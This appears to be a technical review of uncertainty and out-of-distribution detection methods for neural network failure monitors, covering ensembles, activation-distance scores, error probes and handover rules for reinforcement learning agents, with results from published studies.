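Similar measures exist for the spread of a robot's sampled actions and for the meanings of a language model's sampled answers (semantic entropy).

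Disagreement is interesting because a system can be unsure for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from an ambiguous situation, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of predicting how far cars travel in a given time. If nobody recorded the cars' speed, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If speed was recorded but every car so far drove equally fast, the uncertainty about a faster car is epistemic.

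Entropy splits into two matching parts. If member $m$ of an ensemble gives the probabilities $p^{(m)}$, and $\bar p$ is their average, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{KL}(p^{(m)}\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

The ambiguity term is the average entropy of the individual answers. The disagreement term, also known as mutual information, measures how far the answers lie from their average. With two members and two classes, in bits:

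| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average answer is (0.5, 0.5) in both of the first two rows, so total uncertainty alone cannot distinguish them. If the image itself is ambiguous, deferring to a stronger model may not help, whereas disagreement suggests that a model with more training data could.

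In practice the two parts are harder to tell apart. Jaeger and colleagues expected disagreement to work best on new classes, where the network lacks data, and ambiguity to work best on ordinary test images. The second expectation mostly held, but the first did not. On wildlife photographs of new species, one network's error rate among accepted answers was 21.8% with disagreement and 17.5% with ambiguity, while another network's was 16.1% with either. These results come from dropout within a single network, so they are weaker evidence about separately trained ensembles.

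### How well uncertainty finds errors

A classifier's highest probability is a poor estimate of the chance that its answer is right, but a good way to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 80% in its wrong answers. Its confidence in correct answers was usually higher, so confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93. The AUROC was 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.87 for CIFAR-100 and 0.82 for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. These are all errors on familiar inputs, which an input-side detector mostly misses.

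More elaborate methods have not reliably improved on the highest class probability. Jaeger and colleagues compared about a dozen scores on six groups of datasets. The highest probability, from a single pass or averaged over dropout samples, was the best or close to the best on ordinary test images and on every kind of shift except new classes. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that no advanced method consistently beat it on medical images either. On every dataset in that study, errors could be detected with an AUROC above 0.75. A detector at that level is useful for referring suspicious cases to a doctor, but it would still miss many errors at a tolerable false alarm rate.

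A test by Jaeger and colleagues also gives some support to the claim about harmless novelty. The images came from familiar classes but from subtypes absent in training, such as a new breed of ape in a class for apes. For the more accurate of their two networks, the average error rate among accepted answers was 10.5% when answers were accepted based on the highest probability the network gave any class, and 15.9% when they were accepted based on distance from the training activations. In this test, a monitor that rejects answers because the images are unusual throws out many correct ones.

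Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether errors can be detected by making small changes to an image, such as blurring, rotating or brightening it, and scoring how stable the prediction is. In every family of models, this score was worse at finding errors on clean images than the model's highest output probability. With one group of networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

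They explain the result through the margin. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest logits on the original image, and $\Delta$ the change in all the logits when the image changes. The prediction can flip only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2,$$

because the change has to lift another class above the winner. The margin is already available from the original output, so stability adds something only if $\Delta$ tends to be larger for wrong answers than for right ones with the same margin. On clean images it hardly was: at a fixed margin, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515.

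Stability did help where confidence was misleading. It separated adversarially attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the highest probability. An AUROC below 0.5 means the network was typically more confident on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

### Confidence far from the training data

Confidence can also be high without an attacker. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. (The AUROC was still 0.90, because its confidence in real digits was even higher.)

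Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks must assign high confidence to inputs far from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from ReLU units and linear layers is therefore piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

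Take an input $x$ and scale it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so once the line leaves a region it cannot return to it. As there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Its probability is

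$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k^*} e^{\alpha\langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}.$$

Every product $\langle v_l - v_{k^*}, x\rangle$ is negative, so the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows and the probability approaches 1. With two classes, equal offsets and slopes that differ by 0.5, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 2$ and 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$. The proof requires the largest slope to be unique. This is true for almost every direction if no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region, which is very likely in a normally trained network.

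Dividing all logits by a constant, a standard way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the effect. The energy score has the same problem if the winning logit rises along the line, because the energy then keeps falling and the input looks more and more familiar.

The theorem does not cover transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear, and it concerns inputs that can grow without bound, whereas pixel values have a maximum. To check how much this limit helps, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident and then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. On four datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. These images are rather artificial, though. On house numbers, their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 80%, compared with 95% on its own test images. This drop was too small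 to separate the two sets reliably, because a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

### When ensemble members make the same mistake

An ensemble can help detect overconfidence if its members are overconfident in different answers, as in the second row of the entropy table. In the third row, both members are 99% sure of the same class. The entropy is 0.08 bits whether they are right or wrong, so no score computed from these answers can reveal a shared mistake.

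How often all the members are wrong together depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose five networks are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. If half of each network's errors were shared by all five, they would all be wrong in 5% of cases. Shared errors are likely because the members usually have the same design and learn from the same data. If every boat in the training photographs is on water, all the networks may learn to recognise boats by the water.

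Dropout samples have even more in common, since they come from one set of weights. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite this lack of diversity as a possible reason dropout performed worse than ensembles in their tests.

### Making networks unsure where they lack data

The most direct response is to train the network to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, altered each one to make the network as confident as possible, and penalised that confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981 without hurting accuracy. On CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the training data, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.856 to 0.852. The theorem still applies to these networks, and scaling the inputs enough made them overconfident too.

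A distance-aware output layer changes the design instead. The simplest version computes each logit from the distances to stored training examples $x_i$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_i w_{ki}\, e^{-\gamma\|x - x_i\|^2}.$$

Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the $K$ class probabilities approach $1/K$, as Hein and colleagues also proved. Deep kernel learning applies the idea to a neural network's embedding by using a Gaussian process as the output layer, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from a set of learned reference points. Posterior networks estimate how dense the training data are around the embedding and give a deliberately vague default answer where the density is low.

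These layers reintroduce some problems of novelty detection, since they can flag inputs that are new but harmless and miss anything the embedding leaves out.

Randomised priors aim to keep the members of an ensemble apart. The developer adds the output of a random network, which training never changes, to the trained output:

$$Q_m(s,a) = f_m(s,a) + g_m(s,a).$$

Here $Q_m$ is the value that member $m$ assigns to action $a$ in situation $s$, $f_m$ is the trained part, and $g_m$ is the random part. Where there is data, training makes $f_m$ compensate for $g_m$, so the members agree. Elsewhere, training doesn't make them agree, so their estimates should differ.

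Another approach combines the highest probability with information from inside the network. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that the features a network computes can change in many directions that barely affect its highest probability. Their method adds a measure of how typical the features are for the predicted class. It matched or improved error detection in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, with the largest gains where the highest probability had worked worst. Adding feature information may not help on clean, familiar images, where *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports that scores based on confidence alone matched or beat versions that included a feature distance. With only 250 labelled images for calibration, a combination of confidence, entropy and distance could not guarantee an error rate below 5%.

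### Tests in reinforcement learning agents

Action probabilities are harder to interpret in agents trained by reinforcement learning, because several actions can be equally good. If an agent can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, probabilities of 0.5 each do not mean that it is out of its depth. Some training methods also reward high entropy to encourage exploration. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) therefore expected the highest probability and the entropy to be unreliable, and compared them with disagreement. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common method that trains a policy together with a value estimate.

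In the simulated robot tests, the unfamiliar situations had altered gravity, friction or body part sizes. In the Atari tests, they were later levels that the agents had never reached. The table gives the AUROC for detecting these situations in some of the tests. Masksembles, a compromise between dropout and ensembles, switches off units in a few fixed patterns.

| Score | Cheetah robot | Ant robot | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
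|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value disagreement, Masksembles | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Value disagreement, dropout | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Value disagreement, ensemble | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Highest probability | – | – | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Entropy | – | – | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The highest probability is hard to beat for image classifiers, but here it was no better than chance. The two tests differ in what counts as a positive, since Bykovets and colleagues tested for unfamiliar situations rather than bad decisions. Value disagreement was better but erratic, and for the ant robot the ensemble disagreed more in familiar situations than in unfamiliar ones. Some of the disagreement reflected physical instability. For example, it was high at the start of an episode, when the ant is still in the air and no action makes much difference.

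Adding the signal can also make the agent perform worse. In Seaquest, the ordinary agent scored 3,899 points on average, the Masksembles agent 3,524 and the ensemble 123. PPO is meant to learn from its own recent behaviour, but the ensemble's four members learned from shared experience, which Bykovets and colleagues think prevented them from learning properly. The poor detection results for ensembles therefore come from agents that could barely play the game.

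Ensembles did much better in tests by Sedlmeier and colleagues, who used agents that learn the value of each action. They trained an agent to land a spacecraft on a pad, then moved the pad progressively further away. They measured detection with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. An ensemble with randomised priors reached 0.903 on the largest shift, while dropout stayed between 0.28 and 0.48 across all shifts. The priors seemed to help in this task. In a simpler navigation task, ensembles with and without priors scored between 0.674 and 0.958. The low end is barely above the 0.667 that flagging everything would score if half the situations were unfamiliar. But disagreement within the ensembles rose as the agent's reward fell, so it tracked failure as well as novelty.

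*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) reports less favourable results for ensembles. When agents trained on three simple control tasks received only random noise as observations, deep kernel learning and posterior networks detected it very well, while dropout and ordinary ensembles did poorly, even though pure noise should be easy to detect. With milder noise on the observations, the first two methods, which are distance-aware, also became less certain as the noise increased and the reward fell. Disturbing the agent's actions was the hardest case for all four methods, and none has a guarantee for this case.

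## Unusual internal activations and what a trained network discards

A classifier might have 2,048 activations in its last layer before the output, which it reduces to ten logits for ten classes. Scores that use only the logits lose whatever the output layer ignores. A monitor can avoid that loss by comparing the activations directly with those from the training data. However, it can't recover anything that earlier layers have dropped, and this is the basis of a general argument against relying on output-side signals.

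### Distance between activations

Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations that observation $x$ produces at some layer, usually the last one before the output. The best-known activation score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied to neural networks. They record the activations of all training images and compute the average $\mu_c$ for each class $c$. They also compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which describes how the activations spread around their class averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

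$$s(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

The $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose the activations vary independently in two directions around their class average, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. An image 10 units from the average in the first direction scores 1, which is ordinary, while an image 10 units away in the second scores 100.

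With a network trained on CIFAR-10, this score separated house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the highest probability. Combining scores from several layers raised the AUROC to 0.984. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often gave better scores than the last one. A later version, Mahalanobis++, first scales each activation vector to length 1, which according to *MahaVar* (2026) makes the activations fit the formula's assumptions better.

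The main assumption is that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on a network's activations and found that they did not. Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape. It also scales the activations to length 1, giving $z = \phi(x)/\|\phi(x)\|$, and then measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training example:

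$$s(x) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|.$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used $k = 50$ and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average across five datasets of unfamiliar images, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 29% and the Mahalanobis distance accepted 38%. The Mahalanobis distance was much better on house numbers, accepting 9% compared with 28% for the nearest-neighbour score, but much worse on photographs of places, accepting 84% compared with 48%.

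Both scores depend on what is in the reference set. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test in which detectors had to flag memos as unfamiliar to a document classifier, even though its training data and the reference set both contained memos. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.555, which rose to 0.937 after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier. A developer who fills a reference set from operating logs could make the same mistake by including situations that the system handled badly.

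Distance is also a weak signal for errors on familiar inputs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 copies of one network design, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. The highest probability separated right answers from wrong ones on familiar images with an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.632 for the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.500, which is chance, for GRAM, a detector that uses statistics of activations throughout the network. Krumpl and colleagues consider this a strength because they want novelty scores that do not depend on whether the network is right, but it is a serious gap for a monitor that has to catch failures.

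They also found that how well a detector works depends on how the network was trained. The pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC for novelty, far more than either alone. Several of the best detectors did especially well on networks trained with the standard recipe, on which their developers had probably tuned them.

### Probes trained on past errors

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. To build one that predicts errors, a developer runs the network on labelled examples, records the activations and notes which answers were wrong. The probe can then be as simple as a logistic regression:

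$$P(\text{error} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top \phi(x) + b)}}.$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. If a direction in the activations varies a lot but is unrelated to errors, its weight should end up close to zero. A distance score can't make this adjustment because it uses only familiar examples and no information about which answers were wrong. The same training method can be applied to language models to predict factual errors.

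The disadvantage is that the probe needs examples of failures and may not recognise new kinds. Balachandran's results show how much labelled examples can help, though he was detecting novelty rather than error. He switched off parts of a network at random, recorded how its embedding changed, and trained a linear classifier on these changes to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Across 19 settings its AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without unfamiliar examples came close overall. For one newsgroup topic, Mac hardware, these detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the linear classifier scored 0.88. But the classifier's training data included examples of the kind of novelty it was tested on, and a deployed monitor usually won't have such examples.

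### The information argument

The argument that output-side signals can miss important changes has three premises:

1. Activations and outputs are functions of the observation. The network computes $\phi(x)$ from $x$, and its answer from $\phi(x)$.
2. If two observations produce the same activations, no later score can separate them. When $\phi(x) = \phi(x')$, then $s(\phi(x)) = s(\phi(x'))$ for every score $s$, including distances, probes and entropy.
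3. Training rewards a network for keeping what the task needs, and mostly gives it no reason to keep anything else.

It follows that a change can be obvious in the observation and invisible to every output-side monitor.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. It holds for systems with memory if one counts the whole history as the observation, and for systems that use random sampling because randomness adds no information about the scene. The second is a matter of logic, although exact equality is rare in practice. More often, familiar and unfamiliar observations produce overlapping ranges of activations, so even the best possible score makes mistakes. The premise also applies only from the monitored layer onwards. An earlier layer may still contain the missing detail, which would explain why Lee and colleagues got better results there.

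The third premise is the one that needs evidence. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple linear case in which it holds exactly. Let $x = y\,a + s$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the class, $a$ is a fixed direction and $s$ is everything else about the input, unrelated to the class. The network computes $\phi(x) = Ax$ and is trained with a penalty on large weights. Any weight that responds only to $s$ adds to the penalty without helping to predict $y$, so the best $A$ maps every direction perpendicular to $a$ to zero. If $a = (1, 0)$, for example, the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 500)$ produce the same activations, however unusual the second input is.

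Deep networks come surprisingly close to this when all their training images have a similar look, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Yang and colleagues measured how many directions the activations really use. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance in the $i$-th principal direction, the effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big),$$

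which equals $n$ when $n$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none. A network trained on six types of colon tissue had 2,048 activations and an effective rank of 5.2. In six of eight image collections, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. In the other two, rocks and household waste, images of the same class varied much more, and the effective rank was many times the number of classes.

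Directions with little variance can still carry a weak signal that an input is unfamiliar. In almost all the tests, unfamiliar images had more activation outside the main directions than familiar ones. The Mahalanobis distance should be good at detecting this signal because it divides the squared shift in each direction by that direction's variance. If a direction normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.001, a shift of 0.01 adds 100 to the score. But developers often add a constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, which can hide the signal. With a constant of 0.01, the same shift adds only 0.01.

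Other studies also suggest that the loss is common but not inevitable. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) constructed images with different content but identical logits. But *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) rebuilt images from the logits of a classifier hardened against attacks, and at a quick glance they could pass for the originals. Developers can't detect the loss from test accuracy because, as *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) points out, networks with and without it can perform equally well.

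### Missing information and unused information

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that classifiers are the wrong basis for detecting novelty. Activation scores measure whether the network's features are unusual, and logit scores measure whether the label is uncertain, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. The extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tests this claim in detail.

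In its simplest experiment, a network learned to classify CIFAR-10 images as aeroplanes, cats or trucks with 95% accuracy. Its activations for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Presumably the features that distinguish a cat from an aeroplane or a truck also fit a dog, so the network could classify the three classes without features that tell cats from dogs.

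A low AUROC may mean that the network has discarded the information that separates familiar from unfamiliar images, or only that the score uses this information badly. To test for the first problem, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the activations of both kinds of image and is then tested on new examples of each. They count one minus the oracle's AUROC as the error due to indistinguishable features. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the standard ImageNet collection, this error was above 5% even for their largest network, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which had been trained on internet-scale data.

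They call this error irreducible, which is a bit too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate activations that a linear one can't, and earlier layers might contain more information. The oracle is better understood as an estimate of the information available in the last layer.

More of the error often comes from information that is present but unused. Li and colleagues reduced the activations to between 32 and 256 principal directions, choosing the number that worked best for each unfamiliar dataset. This improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for two vision transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But choosing the number requires examples of the unfamiliar data, and the choice does not transfer to other datasets. The directions that were best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and photographs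 of wildlife.

They also replaced the covariance matrix step by step with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into ordinary Euclidean distance. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved with every step. On CIFAR-10, however, Lee and colleagues had found that the Mahalanobis distance worked better than the Euclidean one. The best distance therefore seems to depend on the network and the kind of novelty.

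### Uncertain labels and confident mistakes

The logits are computed from the last layer's activations, so any information missing from those activations is also missing from logit scores. Logit scores can also reflect uncertainty about familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and have several valid labels, so a network is often uncertain which label to choose. Li and colleagues show that logit scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 0.6. If a monitor is meant to detect failures, an alarm on such an image is a false alarm whenever the network picked one of the valid labels.

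The opposite problem is confidence in the wrong answer. A small network that had learned only cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks. Li and colleagues found the same problem in larger networks when they tested 14 of them on three unfamiliar datasets, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Thresholds on the highest probability accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average, and those on the highest logit, entropy and energy each accepted more than 60%. The larger of these networks did better, but on ImageNet-OOD the highest-probability threshold still accepted 56% of images with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, compared with 83% with ResNet-18.

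They report a similar result for language. They tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, trained on text from many genres, on sentences from image captions. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted about 95% of the captions, so the scores were practically useless for detecting novelty. However, the captions have the same three possible labels as the training data. If the model labelled most of them correctly, a failure monitor was right to accept them. The experiment therefore shows less about systems being out of their depth than a test that gives a picture of a dog to a network with no dog class, where any label the network chooses is wrong.

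### Attempts to repair the signals

Li and colleagues went through the usual remedies and found that each left errors behind.

Combining the Mahalanobis distance with the highest probability helped some networks detect textures, but gave no clear advantage on the other datasets. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same activations, they also have the same logits, so neither score can distinguish them and combining the scores doesn't help.

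Disagreement between the models in an ensemble reflects a lack of data, so it should vanish with unlimited familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In a test of a related method, a last layer that represented uncertainty about its weights, more training data made detection worse. But this effect depends on the type of model. In a Gaussian process with a suitable distance measure, uncertainty far from the data stays high no matter how many familiar examples there are.

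**Training on outliers.** A developer can penalise a network for confidence on unrelated photographs, as Hein and colleagues did with noise images. With a CIFAR-10 network, this improved detection of new classes on most datasets, but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy on harmlessly altered images of the familiar classes by more than 10%. Adding a separate "unknown" class also fails to detect some new classes. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown, recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice.

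**Scale.** Larger networks with broader training separate new classes better, but the improvement was slow on ImageNet-OOD. Some networks improved suddenly because their pre-training data included ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, so they had already trained on the kinds of images that were meant to be new in the test.

### The problem with using density instead

If classifiers are the wrong tool, a generative model of the training data might seem better. Li and colleagues argue that this also answers a different question. Let $p(x)$ be the density of familiar data and $q(x)$ the density of foreign data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is foreign depends on the ratio

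$$r(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

and $p(x)$ alone does not determine it. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also argue that the likelihood ratio is the principled score. The ratio has the further advantage that it does not change if someone describes the same data in different coordinates, whereas density does.

Li and colleagues give an example in one dimension. Familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0, foreign data follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate model of the familiar data is centred on 0, and its density detects the foreign data with an AUROC of 0.855. If the model's centre moves far to the left, it fits the familiar data very poorly, but its AUROC approaches 0.921, the best possible value, because its density falls steadily from left to right and the foreign data are on the right.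 If the foreign data were centred on −2, the same model would have an AUROC of about 0.079. A developer therefore needs to know where the foreign data will be to benefit from the less accurate model.

The level of detail the model captures also matters. Suppose half of the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with the breeds equally common within each species. A model that captures the breeds gives any particular dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a cat breed, so every dog looks more unusual than every cat. If the aim is to detect other animals, the model should ignore breeds, but that requires deciding in advance which differences matter.

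No detailed published rebuttal of Li and colleagues seems to exist. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes a similar point about classifiers. Balachandran agrees with Li and colleagues' argument and adds that some apparent failures come from badly constructed tests. The stronger objections concern what the argument implies for monitors.

### When losing detail is useful

Much of what a network discards is irrelevant. Suppose two observations $x$ and $x'$ produce the same activations and therefore the same answer. If the correct answers are also the same, $\Omega(x) = \Omega(x')$, losing the difference does no harm. Discarding it also prevents a false alarm, for instance on a cat in unusually bright light. Keeping more detail can also worsen the network's performance. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), forcing a network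 trained on plain handwritten digits to retain colour made it perform worse on coloured ones.

If the correct answers differ, however, the network gets at least one of the two wrong, and the monitor has to accept both or reject both. Suppose 990 cats and 10 dogs produce the same activations and the network labels them all as cats. Whatever its threshold, the monitor will either miss all 10 errors or raise 990 false alarms. Training data can't show which discarded details will matter later. For example, a game-playing agent whose activations omit the coin it is meant to collect may do well until someone moves the coin.

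An input-side detector has access to the detail that a trained network discards, but has no information about which details matter. One of the detectors that Yang and colleagues compared used a frozen copy of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that had not been trained on the task. It is an input-side detector when used alongside a separate classifier. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over their eight image collections. "Other domain" means, for example, house numbers shown to a network for tissue slides, and "new class" means a type of tissue that was absent from training.

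| Source of the activations | Other domain | New class, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on the task | 0.912 | 0.724 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 0.996 | 0.623 |
| DINOv2, trained further on the task | 0.914 | 0.727 |

The frozen network detects images from other domains almost perfectly but detects new classes poorly, because it has not learned the small differences that separate one tissue from another. The classifiers are better than the frozen network at detecting new classes but worse at detecting other domains. The last row is also evidence against broad pre-training as a solution. DINOv2 starts with rich features, but training on a narrow task removes most of its advantage. Its effective rank fell during this training.

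One way to preserve the detail is to require that different inputs stay apart inside the network. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a constraint of this kind:

$$K_L\, d(x, x') \le \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le K_U\, d(x, x').$$

Here $d$ is a distance between inputs, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The left side prevents two different inputs from having the same activations. But *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that choosing $d$ is difficult for high-dimensional data.

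Yang and colleagues instead use DINOv2 as a teacher. They remove from its activations the directions that separate the classes, and train the classifier to predict what remains, $u(x)$, while it learns the task:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathbb E\big[1 - \cos(h(\phi(x)),\, u(x))\big].$$

The small extra network $h$ makes the prediction, and developers discard it after training, so the method adds no computation in use. For ResNet-50, the AUROC rose from 0.912 to 0.956 on other domains and from 0.724 to 0.776 on new classes, and average task accuracy did not fall. New classes remained difficult to detect. A threshold that caught 95% of them also flagged 59% of familiar images, down from 70% without the teacher.

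## When a reinforcement learning agent should hand over control

A reinforcement learning agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and each one affects the situations that come next. The timing of an alarm therefore matters as much as its accuracy. An alarm that comes after the car is in the ditch is correct but not much use. Ideally, the agent would hand over in situation $s$ whenever

$$V_{\text{backup}}(s) - V_{\text{agent}}(s) > c,$$

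where $V_{\text{backup}}(s)$ and $V_{\text{agent}}(s)$ are the rewards that the backup and the agent would each go on to collect, and $c$ is the cost of the handover. A developer can't compute this difference for situations that never came up in training, so novelty or uncertainty has to stand in for it. Neither signal contains any information about how good the backup is.

Three studies compared such signals by letting an agent act on them and measuring how well it performed. Two of them, from 2020 and 2024, are now dated and used small agents, so their explanations are more useful than their exact numbers.

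### A video player on unfamiliar networks

A video player downloads a film in chunks of about four seconds and chooses the picture quality of each one. If the quality is too high for the connection, the film stalls. Pensieve is a reinforcement learning agent that makes this choice. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a backup called Buffer-Based, a simple rule that goes by how much video the player has already stored. They scored both on quality of experience:

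$$\text{QoE} = \sum_n R_n - \mu \sum_n T_n - \sum_n |R_{n+1} - R_n|.$$

Here $R_n$ is the bitrate of chunk $n$, $T_n$ is how long the film stalled while the chunk downloaded, and $\mu$ sets the penalty for stalling. The last term penalises jumps in quality.

The experiments used six collections of network speeds: two from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, and four synthetic ones drawn at random from different distributions. Pensieve was trained on each collection and tested on all six, which gives 6 matched and 30 mismatched pairs. It beat the backup on every matched pair and usually lost on the mismatched ones. When trained on the Belgian collection or one particular synthetic collection, it lost nine of the ten mismatched tests, and in some of them choosing the quality at random would have been better.

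The player could hand over on one of three signals:

- State novelty. A one-class SVM receives the average and the standard deviation of the last ten network speeds, for each of the last 5 or 30 steps. The player switches to the backup after three "unfamiliar" verdicts in a row.
- Policy disagreement. Five agents, which differ only in their random starting weights, each give a probability for every quality level. The score drops the two agents furthest from the average and adds up how far the other three are from it.
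- Value disagreement. Five networks estimate the future reward of a single agent, and the score measures their disagreement in the same way.

Any of these signals would look good on unfamiliar networks if its threshold were so low that the player always used the backup. Rotman and colleagues therefore set the thresholds for the two disagreement signals so that the player scored the same on familiar networks as it did with the novelty detector. That score was between those of the backup and Pensieve alone.

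On the 30 mismatched pairs, each signal improved on plain Pensieve in the worst case, the average and the median. Novelty had the best worst case and the best average. Value disagreement had the best maximum, because it let the player keep using Pensieve on unfamiliar networks where the value estimates agreed. Policy disagreement did so badly on a few pairs that its average was below that of random choices, but it was adequate on a typical pair, with a slightly better median than the other two signals.

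Rotman and colleagues suspect that policy disagreement fails as a signal because equally good policies can differ. One agent might build up a reserve of video before raising the quality, while another raises the quality early and lowers it when the connection slows. Both do well on familiar networks even though they constantly disagree. A threshold high enough to avoid a handover on familiar networks is therefore too high to catch the disagreement on unfamiliar ones. Value estimates don't have this problem, since all five neural networks estimate the same quantity for the same agent. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results.

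The handover rule raises an alarm when the disagreement has varied a lot over the last five steps, whatever its level. Five steps of large but constant disagreement have zero variance, so they don't trigger an alarm. This odd design may have hurt the results for both kinds of disagreement.

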